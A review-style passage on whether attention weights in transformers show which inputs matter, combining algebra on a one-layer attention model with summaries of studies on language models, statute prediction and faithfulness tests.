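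The clearest early evidence about low weights came from Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models by rewarding low attention weights on certain words and found that the models kept using those words. This shows that a model can rely on a word despite giving it a low weight, but it doesn't show that models trained without that reward often do so. Bastings and Filippova also discuss this work.

### What the algebra adds

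Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, replaced experiments with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It has one attention layer with several heads, and it computes its score from the attention of a summary marker. For one head, the score is

$$f = \sum_t a_t u_t, \qquad u_t = v_t \cdot w$$

where $w$ is the direction that the classifier reads. The number $u_t$ can be positive or negative, while the weight $a_t$ can't be negative. In one film review, both the mean and the maximum attention over the heads ranked "popular" as the most important word. All the other methods disagreed. Only two of them, gradient times input and LIME, showed that "questionable" counted against the film. (LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores.)

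The same model shows when a low weight is informative. Suppose that the embedding $e_t$ of some word changes slightly. It affects the word's value and its score but not the marker's query $q$, and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = a_t\left(W^V w + \frac{u_t - f}{\sqrt d}\,W^K q\right)$$

The whole expression is proportional to $a_t$, so in a one-layer model, a word with a low weight in every head has a small gradient unless the bracket is unusually large. This fits the much higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found when each vector depended on only one word. With a second layer, the formula no longer holds, because $e_t$ also affects the keys and values at other positions.

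By the removal formula, removing word $t$ changes $f$ by $\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}(f-u_t)$. Weights therefore rank words in the same order as leave-one-out scores if $u_t$ is equally far from $f$ for every word. If one word has twice the weight of another but its $u_t$ is only a third as far from $f$, removing it changes $f$ less, at least while both weights are small.

Alternative weights are so easy to find because different sets of weights can give the same output. Take three tokens with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do the weights 0, 0 and 1. With $n$ tokens and values of $d$ entries, there are at least $n-d-1$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the head's output. For 1,000 tokens and 128 entries, that makes at least 871. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Brunner and colleagues separated out the part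 of the weights that affects the output and called it effective attention.

This is a serious problem for treating a pattern of weights as the unique cause of an answer, but it matters less for judging one low weight. The actual weight still multiplies the token's actual value, and the limit on the effect of removing that token from the head still holds.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compared attention with Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result fairly among contributors. They proved that attention weights are not Shapley values, but that Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities, yields Shapley values at least within a layer. Attention flow still leaves out the value vectors, and yielding Shapley values does not make up for that.

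### Tests on language models

Most early experiments observed attention weights or replaced them in a classifier. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, shifted attention inside text generators and checked whether performance changed too. They expected articles, prepositions and punctuation to help a model keep track of earlier text. They added a fixed amount to the attention scores of these function tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. Adding 2 raised the tokens' mean attention weight by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where it rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

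GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B gained an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances and lost 0.3 at longer ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse. But Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five places back, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also tested each LLaMA model with only two random seeds. Raising the weights on all function tokens in all heads could also help some heads and disrupt others. The results are moderate evidence that giving a token more attention need not give it more influence. The experiment did not test whether tokens with low weights matter.

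Another of their experiments found that inserting new commas at clause boundaries did less harm than inserting random content words. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, while the random words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya inferred that function tokens help through the information their vectors collect, not through how much attention they receive. This would fit the relays through punctuation in other models, but the random words were also inserted at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

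They then asked models to recall one of four invented facts and counted how often the right name ranked above the other three:

| Distance to the fact | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 50 tokens | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 tokens | 58.5% | 84.0% |

The gap between the models is what we would expect if attention and recall were linked, although Dangal and Shakya treat it as evidence against a link. LLaMA's attention falls off faster with distance, and LLaMA also recalled fewer names. The trend within each model is better evidence against a link. At 80 tokens, mean attention was 82% to 90% lower than at 5 tokens, but recall was much better than at 10 tokens. Even this comparison is uncertain, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

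Two other studies from 2026 concern inputs whose weights really are low. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word that the model would otherwise very probably have used. When the model chose its next word, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006, whether it obeyed or not. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. These weights were therefore almost useless for predicting whether the instruction would work. However, they are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a single head in which the two cases differ.

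*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares attention with activation patching in a model trained on a number-theory task, whose input has one numbered position for each term of a sequence. Position 31 had the largest patching effect, 0.034, but a weight below 0.01 in the attention head that the study compared. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but was not among the ten with the largest effects. Three positions with composite numbers were among those ten, despite negligible attention. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter in general, but misidentified which ones matter most. These results are direct evidence that an important input can have a low weight, although they come from a specialised model and the comparison uses only one head.

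### Describing, suggesting and certifying

People use attention weights to describe where a head reads from, to suggest which inputs might matter, and to prove that an input did not matter. The evidence for each use is very different.

Attention weights describe exactly how a head mixes positions. Researchers have found heads in BERT that regularly connect verbs with their objects, or pronouns with the nouns they refer to. The weights are less reliable when they are read as describing the words at those positions rather than the positions themselves.

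Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) criticise this step in *LLMs Explain't*. They found that by the middle layers of language models, a token's vector had become much less similar to its original embedding. They also shuffled embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the resulting plots still appeared to show grammatical relations. These plots are a good reason not to trust a pattern just because it looks sensible. The loss of similarity is weaker evidence, since a vector can change direction and still identify its token, as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT.

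Attention weights can also suggest hypotheses. In Serrano and Smith's tests, the item with the highest weight usually mattered more than a random one, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network learned better with the LSTM's weights. Kadem and Zheng similarly conclude that attention is a partial signal, which researchers should confirm by intervening on the model. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) report in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* that other researchers use summaries of attention to detect invented statements and attempts to bypass safety training. Such a detector needs only a reliable correlation, so its success does not show that the weights explain the output.

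Some studies combine attention weights with causal measurements. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores a token by multiplying the effect of patching a head, the head's attention weight on the token, and the length of the token's value vector. A token therefore gets no credit for attention from a head that has no effect on the answer. However, a token still scores almost zero if its content reached the head through another position.

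Showing that an input was not used takes much more than a low attention weight. Kadem and Zheng describe two tests of a faithful explanation. Removing the inputs rated important should change the result substantially, and removing those rated unimportant should not. A claim of irrelevance depends on the second test, but most experiments on attention remove or move the highest weights.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose design makes it more reasonable than most designs do to treat a low-weight input as irrelevant. The model predicts which laws apply to a legal case. It encodes each sentence of the case separately, so the sentences can't mix before attention. The query comes from the text of the law, so no sentence in the case can change it. Each head averages the sentence vectors directly,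 and a small network turns the averages into an answer. If a sentence has a weight of at most 0.01 in every head, and no sentence vector is longer than $R$, removing the sentence moves each average by at most 0.02$R$. The small network could still amplify that change, so it is safer to run the model without the sentence, which is easy to do.

Pawar and colleagues use high attention weights to show a lawyer which sentences supported a prediction, and they test these explanations by removing the most attended sentences. This test can support the claim that those sentences mattered. To support the claim that the other sentences did not matter, they would have to remove the least attended sentences as a group.

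A large language model meets few of these conditions. It has many layers, and its tokens mix from the first layer on. Value lengths are usually less of an obstacle, except for the first token's. Regressions by Cunningham and Muça Cirone showed that setting aside the first token, which is a sink, makes a weight a much better guide to what a token adds within a layer. But the weight doesn't show what other positions have already copied from the token, so even a weight corrected for sinks and value lengths can't show that the model ignored that token.
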